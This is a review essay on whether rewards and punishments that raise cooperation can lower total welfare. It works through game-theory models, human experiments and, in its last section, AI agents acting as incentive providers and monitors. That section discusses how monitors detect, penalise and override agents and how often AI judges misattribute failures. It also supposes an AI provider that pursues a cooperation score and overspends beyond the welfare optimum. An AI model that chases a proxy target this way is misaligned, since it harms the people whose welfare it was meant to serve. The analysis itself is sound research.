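There are two arguments for the narrower measure, though neither justifies leaving out the payoffs that players earn from cooperating after the transition ends. First, a transition in this example lasts from several hundred to about a thousand steps. If mutations occur more than once in that time, the population is mixed much of the time, so what happens in mixed populations matters a great deal. Second, an institution might stop paying rewards once everyone cooperates and resume when a defector appears. Rewards would then cost nothing in the settled state and would no longer be at a disadvantage there.

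Han, Duong and Perc's result is therefore the sounder of the two. It supports a trade-off between cooperation and welfare when punishments leave many defectors in place or when rewards waste part of what the institution spends, but not the idea that welfare falls simply because cooperation has become too common.

### When players have neighbours

In the models so far, every player could meet every other. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player plays only with its four neighbours, then copies whichever neighbour scored highest. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns up to 2 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero.

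An institution pays cooperators in one of two ways. Under the global rule, it pays all of them whenever their number in the population is below some limit. Under the local rule, it pays a cooperator only if few of that player's neighbours cooperate. The global rule converted the population to cooperation only when the limit was close to the entire population, so the institution kept paying almost until everyone cooperated. The local rule could do this for less money because it directed payments to cooperators surrounded by defectors.

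Under the local rule with a cut-off of three cooperating neighbours, the cheapest payment that brought cooperation above 90% was about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest at about 3.0. The simulations set a = 1 unless otherwise stated, so the extra spending was a transfer, and the higher payment raised welfare by producing better outcomes in the game. An institution that minimised its budget would therefore have spent too little to maximise welfare, although its cooperation and welfare targets were aligned.

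In this game, the last few cooperators also add little to total welfare. A defector in these simulations earned 1.8 from each cooperating neighbour, so one surrounded by four cooperators earned 7.2, while each neighbour lost 1. If it switched to cooperating, the total would rise by only 0.8 per round. Any reward scheme that wastes part of its spending could easily use up this gain. In the donation game, by contrast, every additional cooperator adds the same amount to the total.

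These simulations ran for 50 generations without mutation, on a grid where every player had four neighbours and always copied the best one. *Does spending more always ensure higher cooperation* examines networks in which some players have far more connections than others and copying is partly random. There, careless rewards for cooperators often led to their decline, and cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles that drained the budget of whoever was paying. In that setting, extra spending can reduce both cooperation and welfare.

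### Whom the institution should reward

An institution may also intervene in a population whose members already reward and punish one another. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* puts plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders on a grid of 10,000 players. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The institution can spend 1 to raise or lower the payoff of any chosen type by 1 per interaction.

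Peer punishment raised cooperation more than peer reward did, but reward was better for welfare. Paying both punishers and rewarders produced the most cooperation. Paying only punishers raised cooperation more than paying only rewarders, but punishers destroy payoff whenever they act. When rewarders were present, adding punishers barely improved welfare.

Bonuses for plain cooperators did not raise cooperation above its level without an institution, and in some runs cooperation fell faster. The likely reason is the second-order dilemma, because a bonus only for plain cooperators increases their advantage over the players who pay for enforcement.

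Institutional punishment helped only if it targeted defectors. Fining punishers and rewarders nearly eliminated cooperation because it removed the players who kept defectors in check. Fining rewarders reduced welfare about twice as much as fining punishers, even though punishers contributed more to cooperation. An institution that judged players only by their effect on cooperation would therefore protect punishers, when protecting rewarders would do more for welfare.

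The advice against rewarding plain cooperators may apply only to small bonuses. On the grid, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so a bonus of 1 offsets only half of that gain. The paper also analyses an infinite population without a grid, where a bonus of 1 equals the gain from defecting, and nearly all starting points led towards plain cooperation. By the reasoning of Nguyen and colleagues, a bonus well below that gain should have little effect whoever receives it, unless some types already earn similar amounts and the bonus changes which of them earns more.

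Cooperation was also fragile throughout. With a peer incentive that cost 0.6, it fell to nearly zero when the impact was 0.4 or 1, whichever type the institution rewarded or punished. When the impact was 3, fining defectors slowed the decline, but less than a third of the original cooperators remained after 100,000 steps. Each type had started with about a quarter of the population, so all cooperators together ended up below 25% of it. The comparison between reward and punishment therefore concerns populations where defection was mostly winning, which is when fines destroy the most payoff.

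The cost of a peer incentive affected welfare more than its impact did. Raising the cost from 0 to 1 reduced welfare by as much as raising the impact from 2 to 3 increased it.

### How far the results generalise

In *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) review a wider set of mechanisms, including reciprocity and the option to stay out of a game. They argue that many of these have hidden drawbacks that can leave the population worse off even when cooperation increases, and that designers of interventions should make welfare their main objective. They combine mathematical models with simulations and experiments, and try to identify when cooperation and welfare are most likely to conflict.

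The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because The Anh Han co-wrote the 2024 paper, both papers by Nguyen and colleagues, the model with four types of player, and the review. The works also share many assumptions. For example, players imitate higher earners, the efficiency ratio is fixed, and the institution spends the same amount on every player it targets. Sigmund and colleagues' punishment fund is a separate precedent, but it does not involve an outside body.

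The institution in these models also knows exactly who cooperates. In the 2025 paper, Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that, in the population without a grid, the institution has full information about how many players cooperate whenever it decides what to spend. It never fines a cooperator by mistake, and it pays nothing to find out what players did. The welfare figures therefore include the incentives but no running costs. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (2026) adds those costs to the analysis.

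## Where the loss comes from

The welfare side of these models comes down to two lines of arithmetic. In a large population playing the donation game, let x be the share of players who cooperate and W the total welfare per player. With rewards,

W = x[(b − c) − (1 − a)θ],

and with punishments,

W = x(b − c) − (1 − x)(1 + â)θ.

Both lines start from x(b − c), because each cooperator gives up c and someone else gains b. With a reward, the provider spends θ and the cooperator receives aθ, so the population loses (1 − a)θ for each cooperator. With a punishment, the provider loses θ and the defector loses âθ, and nobody gains either amount, so the population loses (1 + â)θ for each remaining defector. Han and colleagues define θ as the effect on the recipient, so in their notation the two losses are (1/a − 1)θ and (1 + 1/â)θ.

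The formulas take x as given. To raise x, the incentive still has to close the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators, which is c in a large population.

### An example with b = 2 and c = 1

Without any incentives, welfare per player (W) is 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if nobody does. Suppose a provider loses a fifth of what it spends on rewards, so a = 0.8. It must spend 1.25 on each cooperator to deliver the 1 unit that makes cooperation worthwhile. If everyone cooperates, W is 0.75 instead of 1. At a = 0.5, the provider must spend 2 per cooperator and loses 1 of it, which is the whole gain from cooperation.

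A reward just large enough costs c/a, so full cooperation yields W = b − c/a. The waste effectively raises the cost of cooperating from c to c/a, which is why Nguyen and colleagues' critical value of a is roughly c/b.

The threshold for a is higher if some players would have cooperated anyway, because the provider has to pay them too. If 40% already cooperate, welfare without a scheme is 0.4, and a has to exceed 0.625 instead of 0.5.

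For punishment, take â = 1 and θ = 1, so the provider spends 1 to take 1 from each defector.

| Share defecting | Gain from cooperation | Loss to punishment | Welfare per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One fifth | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One half | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A scheme that raised cooperation from 40% to 80% would leave welfare unchanged at 0.4. With a more efficient punishment (â = 3), the provider needs to spend only a third of a unit per defector, and welfare at 80% cooperation is 0.53.

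### Transfers, destroyed payoff and oversized incentives

In the punishment formula, the defector loses the fine and no one receives it. If the provider could collect the fine and return it to the players, only the θ spent on enforcement would be lost. With one fifth of players defecting, welfare would be 0.6 instead of 0.4.

When part of a reward is lost in transfer, larger rewards waste more. At a = 0.8 and full cooperation, welfare is 0.75 with a reward of 1.25, 0.5 with a reward of 2.5, and 0 with a reward of 5. Nguyen and colleagues' best rewards are therefore close to the smallest that work.

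An oversized fine is harmless if nobody defects. Otherwise, it has to deter enough additional people to make up for the harm it does. In the example, doubling θ from 1 to 2 raises welfare only if it cuts the number of defectors by more than 40%.

### The cost of finding out who cooperates

Both formulas leave out the running cost of finding out what the players did. A cost of 0.3 per player would lower W by 0.3 at every level of cooperation. In the example, any cost above 1 per player would make the scheme worse than universal defection.

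In *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer model a government that must cover its administrative costs from taxes. Each agent meets four random others per step. Two cooperators who meet earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. The government taxes all income, at 40% in most of the examples, and pays a bonus to the agents it believes are cooperators.

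It judges each agent correctly with probability p. A cooperator therefore receives the bonus with probability p, and a defector receives it by mistake with probability 1 − p. The bonus that makes the two choices equally attractive is

4(1 + x) / (2p − 1).

With perfect accuracy, the bonus has to be 4 when almost nobody cooperates and 8 when almost everybody does, because the temptation to defect in this game grows with the number of cooperators. At 90% accuracy, the bonus has to be a quarter larger. At that accuracy, half of the bonuses go to defectors if only a tenth of the population cooperates.

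The agents also make mistakes. They usually choose the option with the higher expected income, but less reliably when the difference is small. To keep more than half of them cooperating, the government has to add

ln(x / (1 − x)) / (β(2p − 1))

to the bonus, where β measures how reliably they choose the better option. This addition grows without limit as x approaches 1, so full cooperation is out of reach even before any administrative costs. With β = 1 and a 40% tax, the paper's equations imply that the government can afford 50% cooperation at an accuracy of 75%, about 76% at an accuracy of 90%, and about 84% if it never makes a mistake. The addition disappears if strategies spread strictly in proportion to their payoff advantage, a common assumption in evolutionary models, so those models make cooperation look cheaper.

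Vaccario and colleagues then add two costs. The first is for identifying cooperators and applies to every agent. In the basic version it equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy of identification, so it is 2.2 at 90% accuracy, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. For comparison, a 40% tax on the game payoffs of a fully cooperating population raises 4.8 per agent. The second cost is a fixed amount per defector for repairing the damage from defection, as when a government cleans up pollution.

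Repair costs come strictly from defection, since they would exist without any bonus. They make cooperation more valuable but also harder to fund. When few agents cooperate, tax revenue is low and repairs are expensive, so little is left for bonuses and cooperation can collapse completely.

Cooperation also depends on how the government adjusts the accuracy of its checks. If it relaxes them as cooperation rises, cooperation either disappears or settles near 35%, depending on where it started. If it tightens them whenever cooperation is below a target of 60%, cooperation swings between about 40% and 80% indefinitely. Continually increasing accuracy produces stable, high cooperation, but only if someone else pays for the checks. When the government pays, aiming for the highest attainable cooperation usually ends with none, because the government spends too much on accuracy and too little on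 bonuses. Holding accuracy at its best value works if cooperation starts high enough.

That best accuracy is the one at which the agents earn the most from the game, before administrative costs, and cooperation is also highest there. Counting those costs would lower the best accuracy, because near the peak slightly less accurate checks save money and barely reduce cooperation. Total welfare is therefore highest at a somewhat lower level of cooperation. Taxes and bonuses only move income around in this model, so the conflict between cooperation and welfare comes from the administrative costs.

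The conclusion depends on the assumption that each gain in accuracy takes more resources than the last. If perfect records took few resources, there would be no reason to accept less accuracy, though the agents' own mistakes would still prevent full cooperation.

### Whether the loss is temporary

A loss during the transition to cooperation may be worth accepting. Suppose half the players in the punishment example defect for ten rounds, and then everyone cooperates. Compared with universal defection, the population loses 5 units per player in those ten rounds and recovers them in the next five. If 40% keep defecting instead, the population loses 0.2 units per player every round for as long as the scheme lasts.

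Experiments with people show both patterns. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the session. Defecting took 1 from the partner. In half the sessions, players could also punish, which cost 1 and took 4 from the partner.

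A cooperative move thus adds 1 or 2 to the pair's total, a defection adds nothing, and a punishment subtracts 5. The average payoffs below follow from these values and how often players made each move.

| Benefit to partner | Punishment possible | Cooperative moves | Punishing moves | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
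| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

In Dreber and colleagues' experiment, the option to punish more than doubled cooperation in the first pair of sessions, but punishment cancelled the gain even though it made up only one move in thirteen. Payoffs with and without the option did not differ significantly in either pair. Players who used punishment earned less than players who never used it, although both groups cooperated equally often. The highest earners responded to defection by defecting. Punishing was less attractive in this design because it took up a player's turn and the partner could retaliate.

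Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that such games were too short, and in 2008 they published an experiment with 207 people. Participants played in groups of three and received 20 tokens per round (University of Nottingham, *The benefits of punishment*, 2008). Each token they contributed gave every member 0.5 tokens, and they could spend 1 token to make another member lose 3. They knew whether the game would last 10 rounds or 50.

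*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that in the short game, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per round than those who could not, but earned 4.7 fewer. In the long game, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more. Each contributed token adds 0.5 to the group's total, so the extra contributions were worth 1.8 tokens per player per round in the short game and 4.8 in the long one. Punishment must therefore have destroyed about 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short game and about 1.8 in the long one.

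Players in the long game contributed more and punished less from the beginning, so the difference did not come only from cooperation having more time to develop. The threat of punishment was apparently enough when players expected to stay together. Earnings fell sharply in the last round, when punishment could no longer influence later rounds. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* also reports a temporary loss. Groups that could punish earned less than others in the early rounds, but their earnings then rose steadily, while those of groups without any sanctions stayed flat.

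### When the loss persists

The long-game result depends on punishers being safe from revenge. Gächter and his colleagues let players punish only once per round, and anonymously. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) compared this arrangement with one where players could see who had punished them and strike back as often as they could afford. Its 120 participants played 30 rounds in groups of four, with 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. The table lists what players earned from contributions and, separately, how much punishment then destroyed.

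| Punishment | Rounds | Earnings before punishment | Loss to punishment | Final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–15 | 23.53 | – | 23.53 |
| None | 16–30 | 22.67 | – | 22.67 |
| Anonymous, once per round | 1–15 | 27.40 | 3.85 | 23.55 |
| Anonymous, once per round | 16–30 | 28.86 | 1.17 | 27.69 |
| Open to retaliation | 1–15 | 27.64 | 4.19 | 23.45 |
| Open to retaliation | 16–30 | 27.52 | 3.18 | 24.34 |

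Contributions were similar under both kinds of punishment. With anonymous punishment, the loss shrank by more than two thirds and players earned much more than they did without punishment. When players could retaliate, some groups got into feuds, punishment continued, and earnings in the second half were not significantly higher than without punishment. With only ten groups per arrangement, a modest gain could have gone undetected.

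Faulty information can also make the loss persist. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, repeated the 50-round game with 339 students, who had to contribute all 20 of their tokens or none. In half the groups, the record shown to the players wrongly listed one contribution in ten as a failure to contribute. The experiment also included a severe punishment, which took 6 tokens from its target for each token spent.

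| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, faulty records | Earnings, faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| 1 token takes 3 | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| 1 token takes 6 | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

With faulty records, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but lowered earnings by about 3 tokens per round. Earnings did not recover in later rounds. Players punished more than twice as much as with accurate records, and contributors who had been punished unfairly were less likely to contribute again. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that ordinary punishment reduced welfare, although the difference in group averages could be due to chance. Severe punishment brought earnings back to about the level without punishment, because the gains from added cooperation roughly offset the damage.

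Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested how far these results generalise. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat, and recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of it. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered efficiency, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone does, from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave with new versions found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, of borderline statistical significance.

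The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, where each version had several groups, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Efficiency fell on average partly because people already contributed 73% without punishment, which left little room for improvement, while every punishment still destroyed payoff.

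In experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, where games lasted at most 30 rounds, longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. Chat was also by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Talking may let a group agree on what deserves punishment, and so punish less. But punishment can also help without communication. In a 50-round experiment by Rand and colleagues, players could not communicate, and groups with punishment still earned more in the second half than groups without it.

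The damage done per unit spent on punishment hardly affected the outcome. In the formula, a higher â reduces waste, but the formula assumes that a provider sets the size of each punishment. People choose how often and how heavily to punish, and in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment with faulty records they used the severe punishment less than the ordinary one. The combined effect of such features is also hard to predict. Alsobay and colleagues asked 553 people, including 53 academics, to predict the results of the second wave, and none did as well as a fairly simple statistical model.

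### Rewards worth more than they cost

The reward formula has no loss term when a is greater than 1. Whether a ratio above 1 is realistic depends on what the reward is.

Rand and colleagues used such a reward in an experiment with 192 participants in groups of four. After each round of the public goods game, players in some groups could spend 4 units to give another player 12, so a = 3. Players in other groups could spend 4 to take 12 away, and some groups had both options. Eight of the 11 groups that could only reward reached full contribution, as did eight of the 10 that could only punish. Only four of the 16 groups with neither option did.

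The poorest group that could only reward earned more than the richest group that could only punish, but the design made this likely. If everyone contributed and nobody punished, a player could earn at most 32 units per round. If everyone also rewarded everyone else, each would earn 56. Players who contributed nothing could still earn 44 each by rewarding one another. As a share of the maximum possible payoff, the groups with rewards did no better than those with punishment.

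The groups that could both reward and punish provide better evidence for rewards. Among them, those more likely to reward good contributors had higher contributions, while the tendency to punish low contributors made no difference. Rewards also allow a milder sanction, which is to withhold a reward from a free-rider. This saves the player 4 units and the pair forgoes a gain of 8, whereas a punishment costs the player 4 and the pair loses 16 in total.

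Rand and colleagues defend their reward as realistic because people often help others while sacrificing little, for example by giving directions to a tourist or taking a shift for an ill colleague. A ratio above 1 is plausible in such cases, and whenever recipients value something more than the provider does, such as spare capacity or information that the provider can copy. Good opportunities are limited, though, so the ratio should fall as the provider hands out more. If the reward is money or credits from a budget, one unit cannot turn into three, so the ratio a is at most 1.

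Even a genuine surplus may have little to do with cooperation. In the example with b = 2 and c = 1, a provider with a = 3 needs to spend only a third of a unit on each cooperator, and welfare at full cooperation is 1.67. The extra 0.67 would also arise if everyone defected and the provider gave them all the same reward. The fair baseline is therefore welfare under unconditional rewards, and cooperation itself adds 1 to it. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment lacks this baseline, since they do not know how much players would have rewarded one another without a public goods game.

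## What changes when the provider is an AI agent

In the models, the incentive provider could be a government, a company or a program. The prediction that an AI agent will cause the same loss rests on four premises:

1. Incentives cost the provider something that counts towards total welfare.
2. Part of what the provider spends or takes away benefits nobody.
3. Recipients respond to their payoffs roughly as the models assume.
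4. The provider aims for a high cooperation level and not for high welfare.

If all four hold, an AI agent can raise cooperation and still lower total welfare.

Premises 1 and 2 depend mainly on what counts as a payoff and where the resources go, which the people running a scheme can work out without knowing how AI behaves. Only the size of the costs is specific to AI. Premise 3 is about the recipients, who may be AI agents or people, and only experiments can settle it. Premise 4 is about the AI provider and whoever sets its objective.

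Without premise 4, the loss would be avoidable. A provider that aimed for welfare and knew everyone's payoffs could always offer no incentives, so it would have no reason to leave the population worse off than before. A lasting loss requires a provider that aims for something else or has the wrong information.

### What an AI provider spends

An AI provider uses computation to read and judge what the agents did, sends messages, stores records and takes time to decide. The operator usually pays for the computation, the messages take up capacity that the agents share, and a slow decision can delay everyone who depends on it. All of these burdens reduce total welfare, no matter who bears them.

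Monitoring and punishing simple agents can take few computing resources. Alqithami (2025) designed a monitor for large groups of learning agents in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*. It logs the agents' actions, raises an alarm when breaches of a rule become more common, and identifies the agents responsible. It then subtracts a penalty from their rewards or overrides their actions. The design limits each agent to using 5% of its processing time on this, and each link between agents to 128 bytes per step. For 100 agents, a log of a million steps would take up about 492 megabytes.

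Language models need far more computation because they coordinate by reading and writing text. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that teams of five agents reviewing code use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) per run. Between 29% and 38% of those tokens are context that agents read but do not act on. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the messages that keep agents up to date as transaction costs, like the cost of coordinating people within a firm.

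Some of this overhead is worthwhile. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams achieved the most success relative to the resources they used when coordination added 200–300% to the work of a single agent. Below 100%, coordination barely improved accuracy, and above 400% it became less efficient. The most elaborate arrangement also had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with a central coordinator. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites the same research as finding that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents but only 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. The overhead percentages cover all of a team's coordination, so a provider that only hands out incentives should add less.

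Better design can also greatly reduce the number of tokens agents use to stay synchronised. In a simulation in *Token Coherence* (2026), agents used 84–95% fewer tokens for this when they received a shared document only if their own copy was out of date, instead of receiving the whole document repeatedly.

Computation is also getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls about 75-fold per year when a capability is new and 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics,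 science and games of skill, so the price of judging other agents' behaviour may change at a different rate.

If the running cost were all computation, a year's 13-fold fall in the price of computation would reduce it from 0.3 per player to about 0.02. But fines would still destroy just as much payoff. Cheaper computation also does not help when the monitor and the agents draw on the same limited resource. In the API credits example, a monitor that uses 5% of the calls leaves 5% fewer for the team, whatever a call costs.

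Slow detection lets agents keep gaining from defection, and a provider that needs fewer resources to punish may not detect them any sooner. In Alqithami's simulations, the monitor took a median of 71 steps to detect that some agents had begun to misbehave, and its penalties are meant to last 25 steps. An agent that gains 1 unit per step by defecting throughout would gain 96 units by the time the penalty ends, so the penalty would have to be 3.84 units per step over those 25 steps just to cancel the gain.

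### Whether a reward in training costs anything

Many AI agents learn from a reward signal, a number that a training program calculates after each action. Adding 1 to that number takes only the computation needed to decide on it, and gives nobody anything unless the number stands for something real, such as money, credits or priority in a queue. A designer who counts the reward signal as a payoff can therefore make welfare appear to rise or fall when nothing outside the training program has changed.

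This happens in Alqithami's resource-sharing game, where agents request shares of a limited resource and lose 0.2 of their reward whenever they take too much. The table compares ordinary learning agents with agents under the monitor, and its last column adds the 0.2 penalties back.

| Agents | Breaches, no monitor | Breaches, monitor | Welfare per agent, no monitor | Welfare per agent, monitor | Welfare before penalties, both cases |
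|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 12.896 | 12.918 | 13.000 |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 2.449 | 2.475 | 2.600 |
| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 1.159 | 1.173 | 1.300 |

Before penalties are subtracted, welfare is the same with and without the monitor. Better compliance therefore added no welfare in this setting, and the whole reported gain comes from avoided penalties. If those penalties are only numbers in a training signal, the monitor left real welfare unchanged. Subtracting its running cost, which Alqithami measures separately, would then give a net loss.

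In the public goods version, cooperation does add to total welfare. With 50 agents, the monitor raised welfare from 1.325 to 1.337 while breaches fell from 31.1% to 26.8%. At the average penalty of 0.2, roughly three quarters of that gain comes from avoided penalties. Across all the settings Alqithami tested, the median change in welfare was 0.4%, which a modest cost of running the monitor could cancel.

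In the resource-sharing game, compliance improved because the monitor could override agents' actions, and again not because of the penalties. In the group of 50, a monitor that could only penalise agents left the breach rate at 75.4%. One that could only override their actions reduced it to 62.7%, almost the same rate as with the full monitor.

### What mistakes cost

Unlike the institution in Han, Duong and Perc's model, an AI provider has to judge who cooperated, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it punishes a share f of cooperators by mistake and misses a share q of defectors. As before, each punishment costs the provider θ and takes âθ from the recipient. A defector then expects to lose (1 − q)âθ and a cooperator expects to lose fâθ. Cooperation pays only if the difference is at least c, the amount that a defector saves in a large population. The punishment therefore has to be at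 least

θ = c / (â(1 − f − q)).

When f = q, the divisor matches the 2p − 1 in Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer's formula for bonuses. If f and q add up to 1 or more, no punishment works, because cooperators are punished at least as often as defectors.

Once everybody cooperates, punishment reduces total welfare only if some judgements are mistaken, in which case the population keeps losing f(1 + â)θ per player. The following figures assume b = 2, c = 1 and â = 1, so the gain from full cooperation is 1 per player.

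| Cooperators punished by mistake | Defectors missed | Smallest effective punishment | Loss per player at full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Error rates of 10% thus eliminate a quarter of the gain from cooperation, and rates of 25% eliminate all of it. More efficient punishment (â = 3) raises this break-even rate only a little, to 30%. More valuable cooperation (b = 5) raises it to 40%.

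False accusations do more harm than missed defectors. If the provider misses some defectors, the punishment only has to be larger to deter defection, and nobody receives that larger punishment if everyone cooperates and the provider makes no false accusations. An AI provider should therefore punish only when the evidence is strong, even if it misses many defectors. A monitor that misses half of defectors but wrongly punishes 5% of cooperators causes less damage than one that misses 10% of defectors and wrongly punishes 10% of cooperators.

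Rewards are much less sensitive to mistakes than punishments. If a reward is a pure transfer, it still benefits somebody when it goes to the wrong player. With a = 0.8, the loss at full cooperation rises only from 0.25 to 0.28 per player when the provider fails to reward 10% of cooperators and would reward 10% of defectors. When both error rates are 25%, the loss is 0.38, compared with 1 for punishment. But the provider needs a larger budget, because each reward has to be bigger.

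### How often AI judges are wrong

The closest measurements come from research on diagnosing failures in teams of AI agents. A language model reads a record of the team's work and names the agent that made the decisive mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models named the right agent in 57–67% of short records, which averaged 9 steps, and 57–82% of long ones, which averaged 29. They found the exact step where the mistake occurred in 43–52% of the short records and 25–39% of the long ones. The best result, 82% for Claude Opus 5, appears to rest on only 28 records.

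Some of these errors come from missing information. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages each agent received. AI judges named the right agent in 65.9% of cases when they had access to everything, 59.1% when they did not know the correct answer to the task, and 54% when they lacked the inputs and background information. Human experts disagreed in some cases, partly because responsibility is not always clear. If one agent makes a mistake and the agent assigned to check its work misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker.

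Identifying the cause of a failure can become more accurate without a better model. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that picks out unusual parts of a record for the judge to examine. The filter improved accuracy in naming the agent at fault by 11.2%. Zheng and colleagues found that small models often contain information about the failing step that does not appear in their answers. A simple classifier trained on one such model's internal activity found the right step in 47.6% of the short records, compared with at most 14.3% when they asked the model directly.

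These figures do not directly estimate f and q. The failures were honest mistakes, not attempts to free-ride. Every record also contained a failure that needed explaining, so the tests do not show how often a judge would accuse somebody when nobody was at fault.

A rough conversion is still possible if we assume that five agents work on a task, that a defection always makes it fail, and that a team without defectors fails half the time anyway. After each failure, the provider punishes the one agent that the judge names. If the judge is 66% accurate, the provider catches a lone defector 66% of the time and punishes each member of an honest team 10% of the time. In the example with b = 2 and c = 1, the punishment has to be at least 1.79 to deter defection, and honest teams lose 0.36 per player, more than a third of the gain from cooperation. Allowing the judge to name nobody would reduce this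 loss.

Cheaper computation could help here, because a provider can pay for several judgements. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote among three independent judges is wrong 10.4% of the time. When both kinds of error fall by this much, the loss in the earlier example falls from 0.67 to 0.26. But judges based on the same model are likely to share mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

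Errors are also less common when the agents' behaviour consists of simple numbers rather than text. In Alqithami's simulations, when 10% of agents were adversaries, the agent the monitor ranked as most responsible was an adversary 97% of the time. But the monitor's alarm threshold adjusts until false alarms reach a chosen rate, with an overall limit of 5% of steps. At that limit, it would raise a false alarm about every 20 steps in a population that always obeyed the rules. Since each penalty lasts 25 steps, some agent would be under a penalty most of the time.

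### A provider that aims for cooperation

The cooperation level is an easy target to choose because an operator can measure it without deciding what cooperation is worth. It is also the usual choice in research. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* notes that most studies of institutional incentives still judge them by how much cooperation they achieve or how little they cost.

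Nguyen and colleagues point out that requiring a certain level of cooperation can force an institution to spend "beyond the welfare optimum". Their formula for the cooperation level gives the smallest reward that meets each required level. The table uses 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.8 and β = 0.1. Welfare is a long-run average under rare mutations.

| Cooperation target | Smallest reward | Welfare per player |
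|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| 96% | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 99.9% | 2.15 | 0.57 |
| 99.99% | 2.44 | 0.51 |

Welfare is highest when about 96% of players cooperate. Beyond that point, each tenfold reduction in defection requires the provider to add another 0.29 to every cooperator's reward. A provider scored only on cooperation never has a reason to stop raising the reward, because a larger reward always produces slightly more cooperation.

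Premise 4 causes a substantial loss of welfare only if the last few defectors respond weakly to incentives. With β = 1, recipients respond strongly enough that a small increase in the reward converts almost everybody, and aiming for 99.99% cooperation lowers welfare by less than 1% from its maximum.

Mistakes increase the welfare lost by aiming for cooperation instead of total welfare. With error rates of 10%, the smallest effective punishment is 1.25, and the population loses 0.25 per player at full cooperation. Doubling the punishment doubles the loss, and quadrupling it cancels the entire gain from cooperation. But a provider that aims only for cooperation would still choose the larger punishment if it deterred even one more defector.

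One way to restrain spending is to include a budget in the training objective. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (Jin, Collins and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to answer mathematics questions and to consult more expensive models when necessary. The model earned a reward for a correct answer only if the cost stayed within a limit. On a set of 500 questions, it answered 90.0% correctly for $4.65 in its low-budget mode and 95.8% for $5.87 in its high-budget mode, so each additional correct answer cost about 4 cents. The training objective does not include the value of a correct answer, so it cannot show whether the extra money was well spent. It also does not reward spending less than the limit. Such a cap prevents extreme overspending, but it is not the same as maximising welfare.

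Intervening wherever behaviour looks worst can also be a mistake. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied overseers that watch a language-model agent carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator. The overseer can let the agent continue, hand the task to a stronger agent, or stop. When the risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases, but stopping was better in 48% because the stronger agent could not complete the task either.

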